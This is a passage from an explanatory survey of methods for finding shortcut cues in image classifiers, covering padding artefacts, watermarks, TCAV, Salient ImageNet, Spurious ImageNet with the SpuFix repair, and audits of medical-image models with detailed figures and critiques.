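The new discovery was a padding artefact that affected the deep network's "aeroplane" class, which a manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels along the photograph's edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands above and below the picture. In the SpRAy analysis, the aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps between eigenvalues, and one small cluster had high relevance along the top and bottom borders. Nobody could have found this cue by checking the original photographs, because the bands appear only after padding.

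Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by padding the same photographs with random noise, uniform sky blue or mirrored picture content, or by cropping them. On aeroplane pictures, all four methods lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and sky blue the least. On the roughly 4,700 pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score and the other three methods lowered it.

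This is stronger evidence than the tag edits, because it covers thousands of pictures and identifies what the network responds to, which is a smooth, sky-coloured border. However, the researchers note that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes.

The hurdles in show-jumping pictures show why such a test is needed. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the deep network may find that pose easy to recognise. Comparing groups of existing pictures can't separate the effect of the pose from that of the hurdle, but editing the hurdle out could.

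### Dumbbells, ping-pong balls and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks trained on ImageNet. TCAV tests only concepts that a person supplies, so each result began with someone's guess. For two of the best-known results, that guess was based on a published finding.

TCAV rated arms as more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google had already used a network to generate a picture of the class, which showed a dumbbell with an arm attached. Kim and colleagues compared four racial groups and found one strongly associated with "ping-pong ball", as Stock and Cisse had reported in 2017. Kim and colleagues also found that "female" was highly relevant to "apron". They cite no earlier result for aprons, but write that they had suspected these networks were sensitive to gender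 and race.

TCAV's dependence on a named concept was an advantage here because it allowed tests for gender and race, although neither was among the labels the networks had learned. A person's gender or race has no fixed place in an image, and Delzer and Bender tried to sort photographs by gender with SpRAy and failed.

Kim and colleagues did not follow up these findings by editing images, for example to compare dumbbells on a gym floor with dumbbells in someone's hand, or the same apron on men and on women. Without such a test, it is uncertain what the concept directions contain. When they learned a direction for "CEO" and ranked pictures of stripes by it, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. A direction for "female" could similarly include clothing or a kitchen, and the apron score might then partly reflect those.

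The layer-by-layer results for ping-pong balls need similar caution. The association with race grew stronger towards the output, and Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. But GoogLeNet ends in the same way as ResNet-50, so at its last convolutional layer the TCAV score for a given CAV can only be 0 or 1. This may explain some of the increase. The association is still plausible, since two quite different methods found it.

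### Units that detect snow and trees

Network dissection labels units without prior suspicion about a class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version to a VGG-16 network that classifies images into 365 scene types. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

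One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". A threshold on this unit's activation distinguished ImageNet's aeroplane classes from its other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). The network learned to detect aeroplanes without labels for them, in the same way that a network learns to detect a hospital tag.

But a label doesn't show whether a unit carries a shortcut, so an auditor also has to know which classes use the unit. A scene classifier should have a water unit, because water is part of what "lake" means. In a bird classifier, a water unit would carry a shortcut if it raised the score for "waterbird", but would be harmless if the output layer ignored it.

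Bau and colleagues measured this by switching units off. They set a unit's output to zero, left the rest of the network as it was, and tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results for larger sets of units were:

| Units switched off (of 512) | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
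|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for the class | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for the class | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes behaved similarly. Switching off the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues chose the units for "ski resort" on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so the drop did not come from picking units that happened to matter for the test images.

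The right-hand column helps explain why previous work, as recounted in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), had found that removing units selective for one class harmed overall accuracy no more than removing others. Even if a removal leaves the network barely able to recognise one of its 365 classes, overall accuracy hardly changes. A shortcut that affects a single class could escape notice for the same reason.

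Bau and colleagues conclude that the units' object detection is "not spurious", meaning that the units matter to the predictions. This leaves open whether every detected object belongs to the class. The tree unit is a reasonable candidate for a shortcut, because trees aren't part of what defines a ski resort, as snow and mountains arguably are. The study was not looking for shortcuts, though, and does not treat the unit as one. A drop in accuracy can't settle whether it is one, because removing either a core feature or a shortcut that also works on the test images would lower accuracy.

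Switching off a unit intervenes on the network, but it doesn't isolate the effect of trees. It removes the unit's response to everything it detects, which may include more than trees, and leaves any other units that detect trees active. Removing the trees from photographs of ski resorts would directly test whether the network uses them as a cue.

### Watermarks, mannequins and bare skin in ImageNet

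Anders and colleagues used SpRAy to search a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, without a list of expected cues. From the clusters, they found watermarks on pictures of cartons and garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl). For "laptop", a large cluster contained many nearly identical computer-generated pictures with different patterns printed on the lid.

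Clustering relevance in a hidden layer revealed one spurious cue. The class "swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer examined, where one cluster consisted of bare male upper bodies. This cluster contributed only the third most to the separation, and the two ahead of it showed valid pictures of swimming trunks. An auditor who checked only the top cluster would have missed the cue.

For several cues, Anders and colleagues added the artefact to every validation image and measured accuracy. They used a copy of the network that they had trained further on 100 ImageNet classes. The effects varied widely:

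| Class | Cue | Drop in accuracy when every image has the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces | Very large |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle | Clear |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Slight |
| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Little or none |
| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark in the corner | Little or none |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the corner | Little or none |

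The garbage-truck result surprised the researchers, because the heatmaps had assigned high relevance to the watermark and the pictures containing it formed a cluster far from the rest. This is direct evidence that a clear cluster can lead to a cue with little effect on predictions. The researchers suggest that the Alibaba watermark matters little because it occurs in many classes and training often crops away the corner that contains it.

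The largest effect is the least convincing example of a shortcut, because an outline of interlocking pieces is close to what "jigsaw puzzle" means. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that in many pictures the outline is the only feature that defines the class. The Chinese characters on the cartons are a better example, since they have nothing to do with cardboard boxes. Even for these, a drop in accuracy is a rough measure, because an overlay also hides part of the picture. Counting how many images the network reassigns to "carton" would be more specific.

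Some cues look different in every picture, so pasting in one fixed copy is a poor test. Anders and colleagues therefore also computed a concept activation vector for such cues and shifted the activations of other images along it. For the mannequin head, a shift at the fourth layer lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Scores were scaled so that each image's strongest class score had an absolute value of 1. The predictions moved towards the class associated with the cue, which a drop in accuracy alone would not show.

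But the test depends on how well the vector isolates the rounded corners. All the stole pictures with rounded corners show the same person in the same blue stole, so a vector learned from them represents both the garment and the corners.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the cues they found in ImageNet networks by switching off channels. The watermark on the safe had not been decisive. For a picture of a surfer in swimming trunks, however, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly when they switched off channels one by one in order of their relevance on the surfer's bare skin. This agrees with the cluster of upper bodies, but the two studies share authors, who probably already knew about the cue.

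The drop in confidence is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same layer of a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues found that switching off the 20 most relevant of the 512 channels reduced confidence by an average of 95% across pictures of all kinds. A steep drop is therefore normal after removing a prediction's most relevant channels. The channels that respond to skin may also respond to the trunks, so covering the surfer's skin while leaving the trunks visible would test whether the prediction depends on the skin itself.

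### How many cues the audits missed

The image edits show that networks with good benchmark scores can rely on cues their developers had not noticed. The edits do not provide an estimate of how many such cues remain, because auditors can count only the ones they find.

Anders and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They screened 103 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by hand for likely shortcuts. These were the 20 classes whose clusters separated best, the 20 whose clusters separated worst, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher separation score was a strong sign of a shortcut. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, the score predicted shortcuts hardly better than guessing. Some classes in the bottom 20 also contained likely shortcuts, so a low score does not rule one out.

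An experiment with handwritten digits shows that SpRAy can also miss a cue that a network uses. The researchers trained ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. The network trained with coloured eights often mistook other digits in that colour for eights, but its heatmaps did not form separate clusters. Nobody would have known to look for such a cue in ImageNet.

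The manual screening can also miss shortcuts, because it depends on the researchers' judgement of what belongs to a class and covers only cues they could see. The watermarks that Achtibat and colleagues traced from safes to other classes are sometimes hard to see, so someone screening those classes by hand could easily have recorded them as free of shortcuts.

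## Salient ImageNet and the annotation of neurons by crowd workers

Anders and colleagues screened ImageNet classes for shortcuts by hand. Singla and Feizi broke the job into small questions, each about one class and one unit, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to answer them. One such question is whether the thing a unit responds to in pictures of drakes (male ducks) is part of the drake. Their dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains the answers and heatmaps marking the regions the units respond to.

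### Ranking the units

The network that Singla and Feizi used has 2,048 units in the layer before the output, so 1,000 classes give about two million pairs of class and unit. To get a manageable number, they ranked the units for each class by an importance score and kept the top five. For class i and unit j,

importance = (mean activation of unit j) × (output weight from unit j to class i)

The mean is over the training images that the network assigns to class i. The importance is the unit's average contribution to the class score, which equals its average relevance under the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation.

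Here is a ranking for "hummingbird" with invented numbers:

| Unit responds to | Mean activation | Output weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Sky | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Bird feeder | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The sky unit has the highest mean activation but ranks third because its weight is small. The feeder unit ranks last because only 15% of the pictures show a feeder. In those pictures its activation is 2, so it adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the class score, more than the wings add on average. An auditor who looked at only the top three units would miss the feeder unit. The ranking favours cues that appear in most pictures of a class over cues that have a strong effect in a few.

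An earlier method ranked units by how well they predict the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected this approach because a network can use a shortcut cue to classify every image of a class correctly, which leaves no mistakes to predict.

### Why the units come from a robust network

The units come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which learned from pictures slightly altered to fool it. Previous work had found that units in such "robust" networks often match something a person can recognise.

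A robust network also lets researchers amplify what a unit responds to. They start from a photograph and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the unit's activation. With an ordinary network, the changes are often too faint or noisy to interpret, but with a robust one, recognisable things appear. In one case, a heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. Amplification brought out the wires, so the unit responds to them.

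The crowd workers seem to have based their labels mainly on the heatmaps and made little use of the amplified images. In their written reasons, the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, occurs more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. Their instructions were to ignore the amplified images unless a heatmap covered several objects.

### What the workers decided

For each pair of class and unit, workers saw the five images that most activated the unit among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps and amplified versions of these images, a definition of the class and three sample pictures of it. They chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair, and Singla and Feizi labelled the unit spurious for that class if most workers chose a separate object or the background.

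The first round covered 232 classes with five units each, or 1,160 class-unit pairs. Workers judged 160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The affected classes made up 40% of those studied, but this share does not generalize to all of ImageNet because the researchers chose the classes on which two networks were most and least accurate.

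Singla and Feizi checked whether judgements based on five images held for more. For each spurious pair, they took the class's 65 training images with the highest activations, about 5% of the class. They asked workers to compare the heatmaps of the top five of these images with those of the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers said that both sets highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images, each with heatmaps that serve as masks for core or spurious regions.

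### Noise on the water around a drake

The masks come from a robust network, so they can't show whether an ordinary network relies on the same cues. To test that, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the masked region:

noisy image = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the image, z is random noise and m is the mask, with values from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each pixel's noise by its mask value, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With σ = 0.25, a pixel with mask value 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a pixel with mask value 0.2 gets 0.05. Salient ImageNet uses noise instead of blacking the region out because a black patch might itself cause a network that has never seen one to fail.

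An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 95.4% of the drake training images correctly. The table shows how far its accuracy fell on the 65 images for each unit, in percentage points:

| Unit | Workers' label | Drop with σ = 0.25 | Drop with similar total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 7.7 |

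One of the spurious regions is the water, and one of the core regions is the bird's head. The middle column of drops exaggerates the contrast because the masks for the spurious regions let in more noise overall. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with stronger noise on the core regions. In those results, given in the last column, the gap is narrower but still large.

The results for other classes are less robust. For the house finch, adding noise with σ = 0.25 to a spurious region lowered accuracy by 24.6 points, while adding it to a core region lowered accuracy by 3.1. When the core region received the same total noise as the spurious region, the drop rose to 60.0 points, which reversed the order. The order also reversed for two other birds, the coucal and the jacamar. Singla and Feizi describe the trends after this correction as similar, which seems too generous for these three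 classes. The correction isn't neutral either, because it concentrates the same total noise in what may be a smaller area.

In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region. One such pair is enough for a class to count, even if the core region is the least important in the class. The house finch is among the 34. These classes are best treated as worth checking. The drake is one of the stronger cases, because noise in any of its spurious regions lowered accuracy far more than noise in any of its core regions.

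### All 1,000 classes

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) then added crowd workers' annotations for the other 768 classes. Across all 1,000 classes, workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs spurious. At least one unit was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were in 15.

A unit can be core for one class and spurious for another, as with the watermark channel that also detected a puma's whiskers. For example, a unit that probably responds to mountains is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex".

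Workers then checked whether each annotation held for the top 260 images of a class, about 20% of the class. It did for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. One would expect a difference in this direction, because nearly every picture of a bee shows a bee, but if a cue appears in 10% of a class's pictures, about half of the top 260 can't contain it. The masks are therefore less reliable for shortcut cues, which are the reason for making them.

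Singla and colleagues also found fault with the first noise test. It had measured the effect of noise in core and in spurious regions on different sets of images, and some masks for spurious regions covered much of the object too. Part of the damage from "spurious" noise may thus have come from noise on the bird. In their revised test, they enlarge the core mask a little and treat everything outside it as spurious. They measure accuracy C with noise outside the core region and accuracy S with noise on it, and combine the two into relative core sensitivity:

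RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)), where ā = (C + S)/2

The denominator is the largest gap that a network with the same average accuracy could have. If C is 0.6 and S is 0.4, the average is 0.5 and the RCS is 0.2/1 = 0.2. If C is 0.9 and S is 0.7, the gap is the same, but the RCS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Without this adjustment, a network that tolerates noise well everywhere would seem about equally sensitive to noise in core and spurious regions.

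Among 42 pretrained networks, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The robust network that supplies the units may therefore rely on surroundings slightly more than the ordinary networks it substitutes for. The revised test is fairer than the original but less specific, because it groups together everything around the object and can't identify individual cues.

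### Cues outside the top five

Workers found no spurious features for 643 of the 1,000 classes. This is weak evidence that those classes have none, since workers examined only five of the 2,048 units for each class. In the first round, spurious units were more common at ranks 4 and 5 than at ranks 1 to 3, and Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search would need to include lower-ranked units.

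Using a single robust network also limits the search, because an ordinary network might rely on a cue that the robust one never learned. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes in pixel values, so such a cue could plausibly be a faint watermark or a slight tint from a scanner. The blind spot for gender and race, mentioned earlier, comes instead from having workers judge highlighted regions.

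### Principal components in place of units

An alternative method from the same period uses combinations of units instead of single units. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) multiply each unit's activation by its output weight for a class. The resulting contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then apply principal component analysis to the lists of contributions from all training images of the class. This finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on.

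Let d be the difference between one image's list of contributions and the class average, and v_l the direction of component l, scaled to length 1. The component's contribution to the class score is

α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (d · v_l)

These contributions add up to the difference between the image's class score and the class average.

Suppose two units each contribute 2 on average, and the components are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). An image with contributions (4, 4) has d = (2, 2). For the first component, d · v is 2.83 and the entries sum to 1.41, so their product α is 4, which is the whole increase in the score. An image with contributions (3, 1) has d = (1, −1), which lies along the second component. That component's entries sum to zero, so α is 0. This avoids the error in the earlier plaster example, where a single unit looked relevant although the score didn't change.

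The importance score in Salient ImageNet ranks units by their average contribution, while the components are ranked by how much their contribution varies between images, as it does when a feeder appears in only some hummingbird pictures. The components are also orthogonal, which reduces repetition. For "badger", three of the top five units in Salient ImageNet had the same five top-activating images, so workers judged nearly the same evidence three times.

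For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 components with the most variation. For each one, they start from a plain grey image and change the pixels to raise the component's α. They keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class most confidently. A person then marks a component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the top five training images consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoid the object. Starting from grey makes this a stricter check than amplifying a photograph, which may already contain the cue.

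One machine learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained. That is fewer than the 630 pairs in Salient ImageNet, but Neuhaus and colleagues set a higher standard by looking only for "harmful" cues, which can trigger the class prediction when no class object is in the picture.

They also show that a majority vote can be fragile. For "groom", four of the top five units in Salient ImageNet responded to very similar images, yet workers labelled three of these units spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were split three to two.

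### Graffiti without a freight car

To confirm that a cue is harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They sorted the nine million OpenImages pictures by α and inspected the highest-ranking ones. For "freight car", they found 179 pictures of graffiti without a freight car that four different networks all labelled "freight car". For "hummingbird", they found 77, many of which showed red flowers, so they added pictures of feeders from Flickr. The networks labelled two pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

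Photographs that show the cue without the object complement the noise test. Adding noise to the water shows that a network has trouble recognising a drake when the water is disturbed, while a photograph of a feeder alone shows that the cue is enough for the network to predict the class. Because these photographs are unedited, the network can't be reacting to artificial noise. But they contain more than the cue, and a wall with graffiti may also resemble a freight car in other ways, such as having long flat panels.

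Salient ImageNet lists no cue for either class. The omission of graffiti is odd, because the instructions to workers gave "graffiti is not a part of freight car" as an example. Researchers therefore knew of this cue before *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) returned to it with sparse autoencoders. Either none of the five units responded to graffiti, or the workers voted against the instructions, which seems less likely.

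Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of their cues into a benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, with one cue per class and 75 pictures of each. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to mislabel it. Salient ImageNet lists no cue for 46 of the 100 classes. The 100 were chosen from cues that Neuhaus and colleagues' method had found, so this doesn't mean that Salient ImageNet misses 46% of all cues. A fairer comparison is to apply both methods to the same robust network and look at five candidates from each. The components from Neuhaus and colleagues' method still included the bird feeder, but the neurons from Salient ImageNet's method did not. For "groom", the components included the bride, ceiling lights and trees.

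### Scores on Spurious ImageNet and a repair

The benchmark score is an AUC. It measures how well the probability that a network gives a class separates ImageNet's test pictures of that class from the 75 pictures with only the cue. SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, removes the support that spurious components give to a class:

repaired score = class score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

The sum covers the spurious components of that class. If the class score is 12 and the feeder component contributes 5, the repaired score is 7. If it contributes −2, the score stays at 12. The repair needs no retraining. To transfer it to another network, the researchers find the direction in that network's weighted activations that varies most closely with α over the training images.

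| Network | Trained on | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 | – |

SpuFix helps the robust network a lot and the others only a little. It lowers the robust network's ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8% and hardly changes that of most others. The gain might be partly circular, because the same α values define the repair and helped select the test pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues checked this with ten new pictures for each of three cues, which they collected without using any network. The robust network mislabelled 6 of 10 feeders as hummingbirds, 8 of 10 canal scenes as gondolas and 7 of 10 flags as flagpoles.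 With SpuFix, the counts fell to 3, 4 and 0. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the cues do mislead the network and that SpuFix reduces these errors on pictures the α values did not help select.

ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 classes, including some, such as flags and bird feeders, that are only cues in the smaller ImageNet. Networks trained on it score better, which supports Bell and Wang's point that a cue can be spurious because of the list of labels. A network should be less likely to label a flag as a flagpole if "flag" is also one of its labels.

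A network can have a high AUC and still mislabel most pictures that contain only the spurious cue, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. One ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labels more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". It is only slightly more confident when a quill is present. For "puck", the AUC is 0.69, and the network labels every picture with the spurious cue but no puck as "puck". The puck in the training photographs is often tiny or not visible, so the network may have learned to recognise ice hockey players instead.

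### Newer models

The most recent scores are for multimodal models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether they could see a given object. On Spurious ImageNet, where the correct answer is always no, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-1.6 answered yes in 9.5%, 11.0% and 12.5% of cases when the cue was prominent. Without a prominent cue, the rates were 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.1%. These rates can't be compared with the AUC values above, since answering yes or no about one object is a different task from choosing among 1,000 labels.

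Hosseini and colleagues also tested models on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 100 classes. Their method has GPT-4 propose up to 32 cues per class, uses an object detector to find pictures with and without each cue, and reports the cue with the largest effect. A revised version of the paper includes Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026. This model recognised objects in 97.0% of pictures with the cue and 83.3% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model still reported it as present in 18.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.9% of those without it. Because the method selects the largest of many measured effects, it overstates the gap, although a comparison with random rankings suggests that the gap isn't just chance. All the models tested are small or old by late 2026, so the strongest current ones may do better.

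This method needs no crowd workers, but it again relies on a list of named concepts, this time from a language model. It also drops candidates that would be hard for the detector to locate, such as sunlight, so it is unlikely to find a cue that is spread across the image.

Recent studies use Salient ImageNet's annotations as reference material instead of reporting new noise scores. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) generate pictures that strongly activate a unit and ask people whether these resemble the regions that the dataset highlights. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose what a unit responds to, generate pictures of each proposal, and improve the proposals using the unit's activations. They applied this method to the five spurious units that matter most for "bathing cap". It did poorly on a unit that seems to respond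 to graduation attire. They attribute this partly to the starting list of ImageNet labels, which had nothing close enough to graduation attire to guide the search.

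## Shortcuts in medical images

Some of the clearest reports of shortcut cues come from medicine, because medical images contain traces of hospital work, such as tubes, rulers, ink marks and scanner settings, that often correlate with a diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used X-rays from a Spanish hospital that had two makes of scanner. Each make supplied about half of the training images, but 219 of the 248 cases of collapsed lung came from one make. Medicine also has experts who can judge whether a feature belongs to a condition.

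Many of these cues have been known for years, and researchers who now find plasters and rulers in skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) are rediscovering them. In a popular ISIC collection, coloured plasters appear in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones, according to *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021). *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports a rough count in which rulers or other measuring tools appear in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks in that study had learned to use the difference.

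In the study that introduced TCAV, a doctor helped audit a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that threatens sight, from 0 (none) to 4. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, they were high for a sign typical of that grade, but also for a type of aneurysm more common at grade 2. This matched a known error in which the network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

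The aneurysms are part of the disease, so the network had used a core feature incorrectly rather than learned a shortcut. Laser scars, another sign on the list, are harder to classify because they are traces of treatment, like a chest tube, yet the study counts them as diagnostic. Even an expert's judgment about such a sign depends on what the network is for. A scar may help to grade a patient's history, but it can't help to detect the disease in someone who hasn't been treated.

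### Real and planted cues in four datasets

Pahde and colleagues compared several detection methods on skin images, pictures of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each dataset had a planted cue, and the three image datasets also had real ones:

| Data | Task | Real cues | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Plasters, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if from a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images |
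| HyperKvasir, 10,662 gut images | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mainly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mainly with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 ECGs | Heart conditions | – | Constant signal for one second in 50% of recordings with an enlarged left ventricle |

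They trained a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on each image dataset, and a one-dimensional version of ResNet50 on the ECGs. To confirm that the models relied on the planted cue, they added it to every test example. With the black circle added, the ResNet50's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, and the share of other lesions it labelled melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. On the ECGs, overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but false alarms for the affected condition rose from 0% to 43%.

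They did not run this test on the real cues. For rulers and pacemakers, the only evidence that the classifier relies on them is that the units responding to them have high relevance.

### Grouping images, units and prototypes

Pahde and colleagues used SpRAy to group images by relevance, both on pixels and in a hidden layer. They also grouped units by the cosine similarity of their relevances across all images, which compares the pattern of relevance and ignores its overall size. Suppose images 1 and 2 show a ruler and images 3 and 4 do not. Units with relevances (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have a similarity of 1, although one is twice as relevant as the other. A unit with (0, 0, 3, 2) has a similarity of 0 to both. A person then inspects the units that lie far from the rest.

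Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) is a method for finding typical and unusual ways a classifier reaches a prediction. For each class, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the images' lists of unit relevances, treating the images as coming from several overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and share of the data. Each centre is a prototype, and a person looks at the images closest to it and the units most relevant there.

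On melanoma images, SpRAy applied to pixels grouped the images with a black circle, which is always in much the same place, but scattered the images with rulers across the plot. SpRAy applied to a hidden layer of the same ResNet50 grouped the ruler images together, as one would expect for a cue that can lie anywhere around a lesion. Grouping the layer's units revealed one set that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint.

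The results for the other cues show that no single method was enough:

| Cue and network | SpRAy on a hidden layer | Grouping of units | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Group, but not an outlier | Group | Prototype with the tube |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Clear outlier | Group | Clear prototype |
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Clear outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |
| Brightness, VGG16 | Clear outlier | Not visible | Prototype |
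| Constant ECG signal | Group, but not an outlier | Outlier | Prototype covering half the recordings |

The ECG result explains why a search for outliers can fail. Half of the recordings in the affected class had the planted signal, so using it was normal behaviour for the network. PCX does not require a cue to be unusual, and its prototype covered exactly the recordings that contained the signal.

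Brightness was hard to see in the units' example images because a slightly bright chest X-ray looks ordinary by itself. SpRAy grouped the brightened images separately, so a person could compare them with the others. But Pahde and colleagues knew which X-rays they had brightened. Someone who didn't know this would have seen an unexplained cluster and might not have thought of brightness.

PCX also missed a cue with a large effect. Adding timestamps to gut images lowered the vision transformer's accuracy from 93% to 42%, yet none of the PCX prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp. The prototypes differed in medically valid features, so an auditor who relied on PCX would have been falsely reassured about this network.

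Of the real cues, the bluish tint is the closest to a discovery but the least certain to be a shortcut. Rulers and plasters are irrelevant to a diagnosis, but a blue-white veil over a mole is a recognised sign of melanoma. A unit that responds to blue could be detecting the veil, a colour cast from the camera, or both. Recolouring the skin around a mole without changing the mole would help to distinguish these possibilities.

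### Finding the affected images with a CAV or a single unit

Pahde and colleagues also tested how well CAVs find the other images that contain a known cue. They ranked the images by their score along a CAV and, for comparison, by the activation of the single best unit. Both methods use labelled examples, to train the CAV or to choose the unit. The table gives the average precision on new images, which is 1 if every image with the cue ranks above every image without it:

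| Cue | ResNet50 (third block), CAV | ResNet50 (third block), best unit | Vision transformer, CAV | Vision transformer, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

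Across all three networks, the CAV had the higher average precision in 50 of the 54 combinations of cue and layer. The gap can be large in the exceptions. In the last block of the ResNet50, one unit scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the CAV only 0.77.

AUC makes single units look much better at finding a cue than they are. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG16, the best unit for plasters had an AUC of 0.97 but an average precision of 0.32. This can happen when a cue is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a plaster, and a unit ranks 400 clean images first, then the 100 with plasters, then the rest. The AUC is 0.96 because most clean images rank below the plasters, but the average precision is about 0.11, and a person would have to look through 400 images before seeing the first plaster.

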